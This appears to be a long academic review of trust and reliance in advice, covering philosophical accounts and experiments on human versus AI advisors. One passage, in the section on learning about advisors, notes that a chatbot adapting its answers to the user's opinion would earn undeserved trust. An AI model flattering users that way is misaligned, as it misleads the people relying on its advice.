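The idea that trust requires good will goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Her example of reliance without trust is Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed but would have had no reason to feel betrayed. The line between trust and reliance therefore doesn't simply follow the line between people and machines. Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) replaces good will with commitment. A patient can trust a surgeon who feels nothing for her, as long as she expects the surgeon to do what surgeons commit to doing.

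Some critics conclude that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense", a phrase Everett and colleagues quote. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, Freiman (2022) traces this objection to the premise that trust requires a human. Critics also worry that if people speak of an AI system as something that can earn or betray trust, they may blame the system for harm that its developers should answer for.

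In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that some trust requires neither good will nor commitment, only that a person stop questioning whether something will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope doesn't think about whether it will hold, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without checking them. This distinguishes trust from reliance even for the alarm clock. If two people rely on the same clock, but one sleeps soundly and the other wakes at four to make sure it is set, only the sound sleeper trusts it. The clinician who checks a system she has no doubts about may trust it in Mayer and colleagues' sense, but if she keeps asking whether its advice is right, she doesn't trust it in Nguyen's.

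Another reply is that trust can't require a human, because people also trust animals and institutions. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* lists this among the counterarguments to the usual objection. But a dog can be fond of its owner and a bank can sign a contract, so each has something like good will or a commitment, which an AI system could still lack. Al agrees with the critics for a different reason, which is that trust has a function between people that it lacks between people and AI. One such function may be its effect on the person trusted. A colleague who learns that a clinician depends on her has a reason to take more care, whereas depending on a decision support system does not improve its advice.

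A defender of trust in AI might also point out that the company that built the system and the clinic that installed it have both made commitments about it, so "I trust the system" could mean "I trust the people responsible to have built and tested it properly". Critics can accept this, since it makes people the objects of trust. But a clinician may know nothing about the developers, and even honest developers can't vouch for one particular alert.

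The premise that a machine has no good will and recognises no obligations is more open to dispute for a chatbot that professes concern for its user than for a clock. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) defends the premise for language models by arguing that statistical likelihoods in language, rather than any concern for truth or other values, drive their output. Someone who thinks that such a process could itself amount to a concern for truth will find this unconvincing, but would need to argue for that view too. Donati's *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative* takes a middle position, opposing both the wholesale dismissal of trust in autonomous systems and the use of the term "genuine" trust for them.

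Everett and colleagues describe a study in which participants found the sentence "I trust the AI" natural, but not the same sentence about the moon or the number five. The moon behaves predictably, so participants apparently took "trust" to mean more than predictability. But people don't rely on the moon for help with decisions, which might also explain why the sentence sounds odd. "I trust the rope" would be a better comparison, because people do rely on ropes. In other experiments, people applied social rules to computers and shifted their moral judgements to conform with AI avatars, much as they do with a group of humans.

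This evidence counts against the claim that "trust in AI" is meaningless, because the meaning of an everyday word depends on how people use it. It can't settle whether trusting AI is appropriate, just as widespread fear of harmless spiders doesn't make them dangerous. Experiments on advice can leave that question open, because they require only that people have an attitude towards AI systems that they call trust and that could affect what they do.

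### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. The questionnaires that Everett and colleagues compare run from 3 questions to 40 and vary widely in content. One asks whether people believe the system's advice even when they aren't certain that it is right, which is close to measuring willingness to depend on it. Others ask whether a system is reliable, which concerns perceived trustworthiness, or whether its developers are trustworthy, which concerns people rather than the system. One includes the statement "I have already used similar systems", which concerns past experience. Two studies can therefore both report a trust score but measure largely different things. In Aquilino and colleagues' review, nearly every study asked about competence or reliability, but only 24 of the 45 asked about qualities such as care or benevolence.

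Researchers can instead observe behaviour. They measure the weight of advice, the share of disagreements in which people switch to the advisor's answer (the switch rate), and how often final answers match the advice (the agreement rate). All three measure reliance, whatever researchers call them, but the agreement rate is a poor measure when people would have given the same answer as the system without its advice.

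Economists measure trust and trustworthiness with the trust game. One player receives some money and can send part of it to another player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three, and the recipient decides how much to return. If the first player sends £4, it becomes £12, and if the recipient returns £6, both players gain. The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports a simpler version, played by 397 people in Japan, in which each player only chose whether to cooperate. When both players were human, 68% of first movers cooperated and 66% of second movers cooperated in return.

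Other participants in that study played with an AI agent. Everett and colleagues see such games as problematic because an AI is unlikely to value money as people do. A person may also send money to another person partly out of kindness, but has no such motive when the recipient is a program, so a smaller transfer needn't mean less trust. Finally, the game concerns whether the other player will be fair, while a clinician mostly wants to know whether an alert is correct.

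### Reported trust and reliance in one experiment

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) measured reported trust and reliance in the same people. The researchers recruited 300 participants online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw the records of 15 real students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. Each record came with an AI's prediction. The researchers set the predictions in advance so that 11 of the 15 were right, which made the AI about as accurate as people at this task.

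About half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the prediction, and the rest saw it straight away. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three features of the record that best fitted the prediction. Nobody learned which answers were correct until the end. After the last case, participants completed a trust questionnaire with a five-point scale.

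The average trust score was 3.22, slightly above neutral. Final answers agreed with the AI in 73% of cases, and people who had first disagreed with it switched 35% of the time. Reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in either measure of reliance.

Noise explains part of the gap. Each person who answered first disagreed with the AI only about six times, by a rough calculation from the averages, so her switch rate was a crude measure of her tendency to switch. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation that isn't noise. Spillner and colleagues don't make this correction. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.9 and the switch rate's only 0.5, the corrected correlation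 would be 0.25/√0.45, or about 0.37, which is still far below what one would expect of two measures of the same thing. The agreement rate and the switch rate had a much higher correlation of 0.70, partly because every switch to the AI's answer also raises the agreement rate.

Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct, and the separate effects on each support this better than the low correlation does. People who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it about as much as others did. Asking people to answer first had no overall effect on reported trust but raised their odds of accepting a wrong prediction by a little under 60%. Explanations were associated with higher reported trust among those who answered first (3.34 with an explanation, 3.20 without) and lower trust among those who didn't (3.09 with, 3.25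 without), but had no clear effect on reliance.

Both standard definitions tie trust to vulnerability, but these participants were not vulnerable. They received £3 however they answered, and their answers did not affect any student's future. People's reliance might match their trust more closely, or less closely, if they had something to lose from an error.

### Less trust, the same movement

People can trust one advisor less than another and still rely on both to a similar degree. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) studied 6,896 people in 12 countries, who received moral advice from a human or an AI advisor. Some of the advice was utilitarian (favouring whatever had the best overall consequences) and some was deontological (putting duties and rules first). People generally trusted the human advisors more, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still moved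 their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, and Everett and colleagues report that the movement was similar for AI and human advisors.

Landes and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised his uncle a laptop for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the 189 participants believed that it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Participants gave more selfish answers after selfish advice than after unselfish advice, and the supposed source made no detectable difference to this effect. But they rated the supposed philosopher as more trustworthy than the AI when the advice was unselfish.

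In a second experiment, Landes and colleagues changed how trustworthy the advisor seemed. They had 490 people ask an AI advisor for help with ordinary problems, and instructed it to give half of them useless answers. It told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Everyone then saw sensible advice on a dilemma they had already answered. People who had received useless answers rated the advisor as much less trustworthy, but its advice changed their judgements just as much. Selfish and unselfish advice pushed judgements about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale among people who had received useful answers, and about 29 points apart among those who had received useless ones. Given the margin of error, the useless answers could have reduced the effect by about 5 points at most.

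This counts against the view that trust in the advisor determines how much people change their judgments. One explanation is that participants judged the latest piece of advice and paid little attention to the advisor's record. The gap between the two groups' ratings of the advisor's quality shrank by more than half once both had seen the sensible advice. A dissertation by Wolff supports this explanation. In it, people's ratings of how helpful the advice was predicted whether they revised their moral decisions, while AI and human advice had comparable effects.

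People don't seem to have weighed the arguments closely, however. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, with 663 people, a recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma moved judgements as far as one backed by good reasons. Only absurd reasons, such as that laptops might feel underappreciated, moved people against the recommendation. Landes and colleagues think that people follow advice when it "seems good enough". These dilemmas have no answer that anyone can look up, so the result may not carry over to factual questions, where Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people gave more weight to good advisors.

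The wording of the question may also affect trust ratings. In the experiment with the supposed philosopher, participants rated the advice as equally good whether it was labelled as coming from the human or the AI, but they rated the human as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. Perhaps they thought that trusting someone involves good will or commitment, as Baier and Hawley hold, and gave the AI a lower rating for lacking them. The lower rating would then reflect what people mean by "trust", and wouldn't show that they expected worse advice from the AI.

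## Trust as a shortcut for settling the conflict

People sometimes trust one advisor less than another and still follow both to the same degree. That is awkward for the common view that trust settles the conflict between a decision-maker's opinion and an advisor's. The view rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The weight that advice deserves depends on how accurate the advisor is and on how far its errors are independent of the decision-maker's.
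2. Decision-makers seldom know either of these things, and finding out is costly.
3. They therefore judge the advisor by cues, such as how sure it sounds or how often it has agreed with them, and trust sums up that judgement.
4. Trust then sets how far they move towards the advice.

The premises do not distinguish between human advisors and programs. If they hold, trust serves the same purpose with a decision support system as with a colleague, at least when the user knows equally little about both.

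The idea that trust stands in for missing knowledge is older than research on advice. In *Vertrauen* (1968), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of reducing complexity. The future holds more possibilities than anyone can consider, and a person who trusts acts as if some of them will not happen. A clinician who trusts an alert about an antibiotic stops asking whether the system has misread the dose or whether its developers ever tested it on infants. She hasn't ruled these things out, and for Luhmann trust always goes beyond the evidence for it. He thought distrust also reduces complexity, since someone who dismisses every alert has little to think about. A person who neither trusts nor distrusts the system has to examine each alert on its merits. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) similarly argues that people who trust an advisor are more likely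 to follow the advice without checking it carefully.

The formula for the best weight supports the premise about accuracy and independence, but it assumes the decision-maker knows only the advisor's average error. When advice comes with reasons or is easy to check, as Njeri's alert was, its merits can matter more than the advisor's record. People may also want something other than accuracy from advice, such as emotional support or backing for a view they already hold. The argument therefore applies to advice that people want for its accuracy and can't easily check.

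### Learning about an advisor without seeing outcomes

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked whether people can learn how good an advisor is when nobody tells them the right answers. Their participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, judged which box held more, and said how sure they were. A virtual advisor then gave its opinion, and the participants answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 70% of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half got no such feedback.

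Someone who never hears the tone can still notice how often an advisor agrees with her. On a question with two possible answers, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the share of questions that she gets right and b is the advisor's share. A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, but the gap is small. By a rough calculation, she would need about 300 encounters with each advisor to tell them apart with reasonable certainty. If she learned who was right each time, about 40 would do.

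Her own confidence can help her tell the two advisors apart faster. When she feels sure and is right 95% of the time, they will agree with her 77% and 59% of the time, and about 50 such questions with each advisor are enough to tell them apart. When she is guessing, each agrees with her half the time, so their agreement doesn't help her distinguish them. Pescetelli and Yeung therefore suggest that people give an advisor's agreement more weight when they felt sure of their own answer, a strategy called agreement-in-confidence.

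In their first experiment, 46 people met four advisors about 100 times each. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants rated the more accurate advisors as more competent and moved further towards their opinions, and whether they heard the tone made no reliable difference. Among those who heard nothing, the advisors' accuracy clearly affected how far people moved, but its effect on the ratings fell just short of statistical significance. So people who never see outcomes can still learn about an advisor's quality, though slowly and roughly, provided that the advisor's errors are independent of theirs.

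Pescetelli and Yeung removed that condition in a second experiment with another 46 people. They programmed four advisors to agree or disagree depending on whether the participant's first answer was right. The table shows what a participant could expect in ten encounters with each advisor if her first answer was right about seven times.

| Advisor | Agrees when she is right (of 7) | Agrees when she is wrong (of 3) | Total agreements | Times the advisor is right |
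|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

The inaccurate advisor that often agrees with the participant agrees with 83% of her wrong answers and 79% of her right ones, so its agreement should, if anything, make her slightly less sure. The accurate advisor that agrees less often is much more useful, because when it disagrees with the participant, she is wrong in 62.5% of cases.

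Participants who heard no tone gave higher ratings to the advisors who agreed with them more. Agreement accounted for roughly 18% of the variation in their ratings, and accuracy had no detectable effect. Participants who heard the tone could learn who was right. They still preferred advisors who agreed with them, but less strongly. Agreement accounted for 6% of the variation in their ratings, and accuracy for about 20%.

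A third experiment tested the role of confidence. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more when participants were right and felt sure, and another when they were right but felt unsure. Participants who heard no tone gave their highest ratings to the advisor who backed their confident answers. They clearly preferred this advisor to the third, neutral one, but its lead over the advisor who backed their unsure answers could be due to chance. Participants who heard the tone gave their highest ratings to the advisor who backed their unsure answers. That preference makes sense because support is most useful to a person in doubt, and this advisor agreed with 80% of participants' correct unsure answers but only 30% of their wrong answers.

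A decision support system trained on clinicians' past diagnoses may learn the mistakes that clinicians commonly make. It would then agree with a clinician who makes the same mistakes, and so earn trust it doesn't deserve. A chatbot that adapts its answer to the user's opinion would earn undeserved trust in the same way. In Pescetelli and Yeung's computer simulations of larger groups, agents with the same bias came to trust one another and distrust the rest, but only when they received no feedback.

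### Confidence, shared values and trust

Many advisors also show the decision-maker how sure they are. Price and Stone (2004) used the term "confidence heuristic" for people's tendency to assume that a more confident advisor is more accurate. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that people rely on this heuristic when feedback about the advisor is unavailable or costly, which is when, according to the argument, they need a cue. Confidence is a poor cue if advisors lose nothing by sounding sure. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, however, people who score higher on a test of reflective thinking tend to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation makes certainty plausible.

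Janet Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol studied trust and confidence together in *Trust, Confidence, and Expertise in a Judge-Advisor System* (2001). According to Haran and Weisel's summary, decision-makers who trusted their advisors more took more of their advice and felt more confident after using it. The argument predicts this result, but a correlation between trust and advice use doesn't show that trust sums up the cues.

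A later paper by Van Swol and Sniezek (2005) comes closer to testing that. They compared five factors that might lead a decision-maker to match an expert's advice: her trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, any earlier relationship between the two, and her power to set the advisor's pay. Trust and the advisor's confidence both correlated with matching, but only the advisor's confidence remained in a stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction.

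This result is the opposite of what the argument predicts. If trust sums up the cues, the advisor's confidence should not help predict a decision-maker's choices once we know how much she trusts the advisor. Here, confidence predicted her choices and trust added nothing detectable to the prediction.

A noisy measure of trust could produce the same result. Even if confidence affects matching only through trust, it will look like the better predictor when it correlates more closely with people's real trust than their questionnaire answers do. If the correlation between confidence and real trust is 0.8, this happens whenever the questionnaire's reliability is below 0.64, the square of 0.8. If the correlation is 0.6, the reliability has to be below 0.36, which is very poor. Noise can therefore explain the result without contradicting the premise, but only if the advisor's confidence correlates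 very strongly with how much people trust it or if the questionnaire is bad.

Van Swol and Sniezek's second experiment fits the argument better. They did not assign the roles of decision-maker and advisor, and the less expert member of each pair, who had more to gain from their partner's knowledge, trusted them more than the expert did.

In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, how confident an advisor sounded seems to have had its own effect on participants. Each advisor sounded sure half the time, so none was more confident than the others overall. Participants still shifted their judgments much further when an advisor said "I'm sure" than when the same advisor said "I think". The advisor's stated confidence accounted for about 12% of the variation in how far they shifted, and the advisor's accuracy for about 2%. Trust in an advisor can't explain why a participant follows that advisor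 on one question and not on the next, unless "trust" means her attitude to each piece of advice.

Shared values are a cue with no direct connection to accuracy. Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, had 152 students in London estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing and travelling by bus. For each activity, the students saw one estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. One source was typically off by 5% of the true figure and the other by 20%. The students learned the true figures for the first 16 activities but not for the next 16. A photograph and a short text introduced a representative of each source. The researchers made one representative's answers to five questions about values match the student's, and made the other's the opposite.

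Twyman and colleagues scored both the use of advice and stated trust from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the student treated the two sources equally and higher scores favouring the more accurate one. The average score for use was 0.61 when the government agency was more accurate and 0.58 when the consumer organisation was, compared with 0.57 and 0.55 for stated trust. Students therefore favoured the more accurate source slightly more when using advice than when rating their trust, but far less than they should have, since errors of 5% and 20% meant that the better source deserved 16 times the weight of the other. They also favoured the source whose representative shared their values, in both their ratings and their estimates.

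### Trust and evidence in fact-checking

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured trust in an AI system and the use of its advice among 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight claims, such as that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never produce as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict of true or false, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and buttons that opened the two documents behind the verdict. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. After the last claim, participants rated ten statements about their trust in the system.

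People who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in use, compared with about 6% in Spillner and colleagues' experiment with student records. Part of the link comes from the questionnaire, because agreeing with one of its statements, "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me", is close to reporting what one has just done. But each person made only eight choices, and the resulting noise would weaken the correlation.

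Trust also correlated at −0.29 with how often people said they had based a decision on the documents. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This is close to Luhmann's view that people who withhold trust have to do the work it would have saved them. But reading the documents can also lower trust, as other participants described losing it when they found that a verdict contradicted the documents. Trusting people didn't simply skip the check either, since 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim.

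Warren and colleagues report a correlation of 0.425 overall between trust and using the AI's verdicts, but negative correlations within each group, of −0.35 in two groups and −0.17 in the third. A correlation can be positive overall and negative within every group, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox, but here that would require the groups with higher average trust to have used the AI much more. The three groups differed too little to produce this pattern. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, and they used the AI's verdict in 52%, 58% and 54% of cases.

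The most likely explanation is a labelling error. The three negative figures average −0.29, exactly the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they probably are that correlation within each group. If so, the positive correlation between trust and following the AI stands, and the study contains no evidence that people with more trust followed it less.

Trust doesn't explain why participants used 73% of the correct verdicts but only 36% of the wrong ones. Each person's rating of the system was a single score for all eight claims, so it can't be the reason she accepted one verdict and rejected another. She must have responded to something that differed between claims. The AI's stated certainty was part of it, since participants used 63% of the more certain verdicts and 47% of the less certain ones. The documents probably had a larger effect. People have less need to use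 trust as a shortcut when they can easily check the advice.

### Averaging with a steady weight

A rival account leaves out trust as a separate step. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) argue in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that many people average their own answer with the machine's. Averaging here means moving a fixed fraction of the way toward the machine's answer, not necessarily half, however far that answer is from their own.

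Their 89 participants estimated the shares of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation on a second scale, and answered again. They then saw the true figure. The recommendations were at first within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, later within 10, and finally within 1.5 again. The table compares the average weight participants gave the recommendations with a rough estimate of the best weight, based on the size of the errors and assuming the errors were independent.

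| Phase | Average error of first answers | Average error of recommendations | Weight given | Best weight (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Love and colleagues fitted three models to each person's answers in the two accurate phases. In the first, people move a fixed fraction of the way from their own answer to the recommendation. In the second, they move a larger fraction when the recommendation is far from their answer, as if they doubted themselves. In the third, they move a smaller fraction when it is far away, as if they doubted the machine. The fixed-fraction model fitted best in both phases for 36 of the 89 people, and in at least one phase for 77. The self-doubt model fitted best in both phases for only 4 people, and the machine-doubt model for nobody. Moving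 a fixed fraction was therefore the most common pattern, but fewer than half of the participants showed it consistently.

This account describes how people apply a weight but does not explain where the weight comes from. The weight fell when the machine got worse and rose when it improved, so people were judging the machine. A defender of the shortcut argument can say that this judgement is trust, and that trust sets the weight people then apply to every recommendation. The response to the first poor recommendation supports this argument. Before they could learn that it was wrong, people gave it an average weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the one before. The machine's earlier recommendations had been good enough that people gave a surprising one only slightly less weight.

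Love and colleagues themselves treat the weight as a measure of trust. The premise that trust sets how far people move is then true by definition, so it can't explain why they move that far. Love and colleagues propose modelling how accurate people believe themselves and the machine to be. Trust would then have no separate role, as in Liu and Sinchaisri's model.

### Whether to use advice, and how much

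Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, propose that people first decide whether to use advice at all (activation) and then decide how far to change their answer (integration). A belief about the advisor might affect either stage, and the average weight given to advice would combine the two.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the model on four tasks with 436 people in the United States. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person's income was above $50,000. They marked their answer and how sure they were on a single sliding scale, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people, and could then move the slider. The researchers told everyone that the advice was right 80% of the time. They counted the advice as used if the participant moved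 the slider by more than 3.5% of its length. Participants used the advice in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the label.

At the end, participants said whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task. Those who had more faith in the source advising them were more likely to use its advice, with the odds rising about 28% for each standard deviation increase in this belief (a coefficient of 0.244 in a logistic regression). Among people who did use the advice, the belief had almost no connection with how far they moved their answer (a coefficient of 0.001). People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to use the advice and moved less if they did.

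If this is right, the premise that trust determines how far people move toward advice needs changing, because a good opinion of the advisor makes people consider the advice, while other things, such as their own confidence, determine how far they move. But the evidence that this opinion affects whether people consider the advice is uneven. Vodrahalli and colleagues found an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom and a smaller, uncertain one in Asia. When they told people in the painting task that the advice was 65% accurate instead of 80%, the estimated effect was about zero, and when they said 95%, it was negative. Among 37 dermatologists who judged whether to biopsy a skin lesion, opinion of the advisor had no clear effect at either stage.

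The two-stage model is close to Himmelstein and Budescu's, in which people first choose to decline advice, adopt it or compromise. It is harder to reconcile with the steady weights that Love and colleagues found. They saw clusters of weights at 0 and 1, which would suggest separate choices to ignore or adopt advice, only when they rounded values outside that range to 0 or 1. About 26% of the weights lay outside the range, probably because people can't place a mouse pointer exactly.

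Feedback may explain the rest of the disagreement. Love and colleagues' participants answered the same kind of question about a hundred times and saw the correct answer after each one, so they could settle on a weight for the advice that worked. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants never learned who was right and had to decide each time whether the advice was worth using. Most clinicians are probably closer to the second group.

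### Does trust cause reliance?

These correlations between trust and the use of advice have more than one possible explanation. Trust may lead people to follow advice. But someone who has accepted an AI's verdict five times may also conclude from her own behaviour that she must trust it, especially if the questionnaire comes at the end. Or she may have found the advice convincing on its merits, and therefore both followed it and thought well of its source. Önkal and colleagues, however, found no link between stated trust and the use of forecasting advice.

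To separate these explanations, researchers have to manipulate trust and see whether reliance changes with it. Landes and colleagues lowered trust in an AI by having it give useless answers, but its later advice kept its effect.

Haran and Weisel got a different result with a cue unrelated to accuracy. Before the advice task, each participant learned whether the advisor had sent them all ten points in a trust game, which showed trust, or only one. Participants gave more weight to estimates from advisors who had trusted them, whether the advice was good or poor. As a result, they made better use of good advice but relied too much on poor advice.

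The cue thus changed reliance, but not necessarily through trust. Haran and Weisel found signs that participants saw trusting advisors as more competent and also wanted to return the favour. Someone who follows advice to return a favour may not trust it at all. Returning a favour can't be the whole explanation, because participants responded similarly to advisors who had shown trust in other people. It would also be an odd reason to follow a program's advice, so the effect of perceived competence is more likely to carry over to decision support systems.

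A better test would vary what people know as well as whom they trust:

1. Everyone answers the same questions, sees the same advice and answers again.
2. The researchers choose at random who gets a reason to trust the advisor that is unrelated to accuracy, such as shared values.
3. They also choose at random who learns the typical errors of both parties and how to work out the best weight from them.
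4. A separate group, treated in the same way, rates its trust in the advisor before giving final answers. Asking the main group might change its behaviour.

If trust is a shortcut, shared values should raise the weight of advice among people who don't know about the errors and make little difference among those who do. If shared values raise the weight equally in both groups, trust affects reliance but isn't merely a substitute for knowledge. If they raise trust ratings but not the weight of advice in either group, this kind of trust doesn't cause reliance. Researchers could then tell half of each group that the advisor is a person and the other half that it is a program, and compare the size of the effect.

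In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, an advisor's tendency to agree with people explained about 6% of the variation in how far they changed their judgments when they never learned who was right, and about 1% when they did. With 23 people in each group, that difference could be chance. If it is real, learning who was right weakens the misleading effect of agreement without removing it.

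## The same advice labelled as a person's or a machine's

Researchers can compare trust in people and machines by running a judge-advisor experiment with identical advice, labelled as coming from either a person or a machine. Keeping the advice identical prevents either source from gaining influence just by giving better advice. Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good human advice, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Some experiments with this design have found aversion, some have found appreciation, and some have found neither.

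### What a label changes

In the formula for the weight of advice, the weight depends on how large the decision-maker expects the advisor's errors to be, and a label like "expert" or "algorithm" is a clue to their size. Someone who thinks algorithms forecast better than people has a reason to give more weight to a forecast labelled as an algorithm's, so it would be odd to call this a prejudice. Some researchers tell participants nothing about accuracy, which tests what people infer from the label. Others tell both groups that the source has the same record, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did when they described all advice as right 80% of the time. This tests whether people still care where advice comes from once they know how accurate it is.

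The comparison should also be between two advisors. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that many earlier experiments asked people to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. People who keep their own answer may distrust algorithms, or they may discount everyone's advice, as most people do. To separate the two explanations, one of their experiments told 403 people that they would rank a US state by its number of departing air passengers and would earn a larger bonus for a more accurate rank. Before making or seeing any estimate, each person chose whose estimate would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose a statistical model's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own. Much of the apparent resistance to algorithms in such choices is probably attachment to one's own opinion.

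The researcher also needs advice that can carry either label. Logg and colleagues mostly used the average of earlier participants' estimates. The estimates came from people, and averaging them takes a very simple algorithm, so both labels were true. Other researchers misstate the source, and then can't be sure that participants believe them.

### Stock prices in 2009, body weights and songs in 2019

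Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues applied the design to stock prices in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods on forecast adjustments* (2009). Participants who believed the advice came from an expert moved their forecasts 39% of the way towards it, while those who believed it came from a statistical model moved theirs 28%. On average, someone who forecast 100 and saw advice of 120 would have ended at 107.8 if the advice was labelled as an expert's and at 105.6 if it was labelled as a model's.

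The formula turns these weights into beliefs. A weight of 0.39 fits a decision-maker who expects the advisor's error variance to be 1.6 times her own, and a weight of 0.28 fits one who expects it to be 2.6 times her own. Participants behaved as if they expected the model's typical error to be about 28% larger than the expert's. (This treats the averages as if they described one person.)

Önkal and colleagues also asked about trust. Participants rated their trust in the expert at 5.0 out of 7 and in the model at 4.7. The label with more trust also had more influence, which fits the view that trust determines how much weight people give advice. But among people who had read the same label, those who reported more trust did not move significantly further toward the advice. If the label worked by changing trust, they should have, though a crude trust rating could hide such a link. The experiment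 shows that the label changed reliance but leaves open whether trust was the reason. It also cannot show whether trust matters more for one kind of advisor, since it detected no effect of trust for either.

In the second study, participants received advice from two sources. Two sources labelled as statistical models had as much influence as two labelled as experts, but when one was labelled as a model and the other as an expert, the expert had more influence. This is hard to reconcile with the first study, which found a gap even though no participant saw both labels. Perhaps a second opinion reassures people about a model as long as no expert is available, but the two studies can't confirm that.

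Ten years later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite. The table shows the average weight people gave to the same number under each label.

| What people estimated | Who the "people" behind the advice were | Participants | Weight if from people | Weight if from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | Earlier participants, averaged | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next chart position of ten songs | 275 earlier participants, averaged | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
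| How much one stranger would like another | 48 earlier participants, averaged | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight from a photograph | One other participant | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the first of these experiments, the advice was 163 pounds and the person weighed 164, so participants who moved further towards the advice also became more accurate. Their confidence rose by 8.6 points out of 100 when the advice came from an algorithm and by 4.5 when it came from other people. By the same calculation as before, participants behaved as if they expected other people's typical error to be 38% larger than the algorithm's. The gap was about as large when the advice concerned romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues showed the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, mostly from judgement and decision making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted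 algorithm aversion, meaning that participants would rely more on the advice from people.

Showing both labels together didn't reverse the result. In the last experiment, another 52 people could choose between advice from another participant and advice from an algorithm, and 39 chose the algorithm. But Önkal and colleagues' participants favoured the human when they saw both labels. Seeing both sources may simply make people act on whichever preference they have, since it doesn't consistently push them towards humans or machines.

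People can show algorithm appreciation and still heavily underuse algorithms. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people exactly where the advice came from. Some received the estimate of one person picked at random from 314, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. They gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. If errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight is 0.5 for one equally accurate stranger and 314/315, or almost 1, for the average of 314 such people. Participants therefore should have given the algorithm about twice the weight they gave the stranger, but they gave it less than one and a half times as much. They appreciated the algorithm by the usual definition, but fell further short of the best weight for it than for the stranger.

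### Professionals

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 people recruited online with 70 professionals who worked on US national security. Everyone estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probability of three events in politics and business, such as Britain starting the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these events came from a forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it was the tournament's average forecast, and others read that it came from an algorithm.

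The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave very little weight to advice from either source, usually less than the 30% or so that is typical of such experiments. A manager who saw only how they treated the algorithm's advice could easily have mistaken this for a special aversion to machines.

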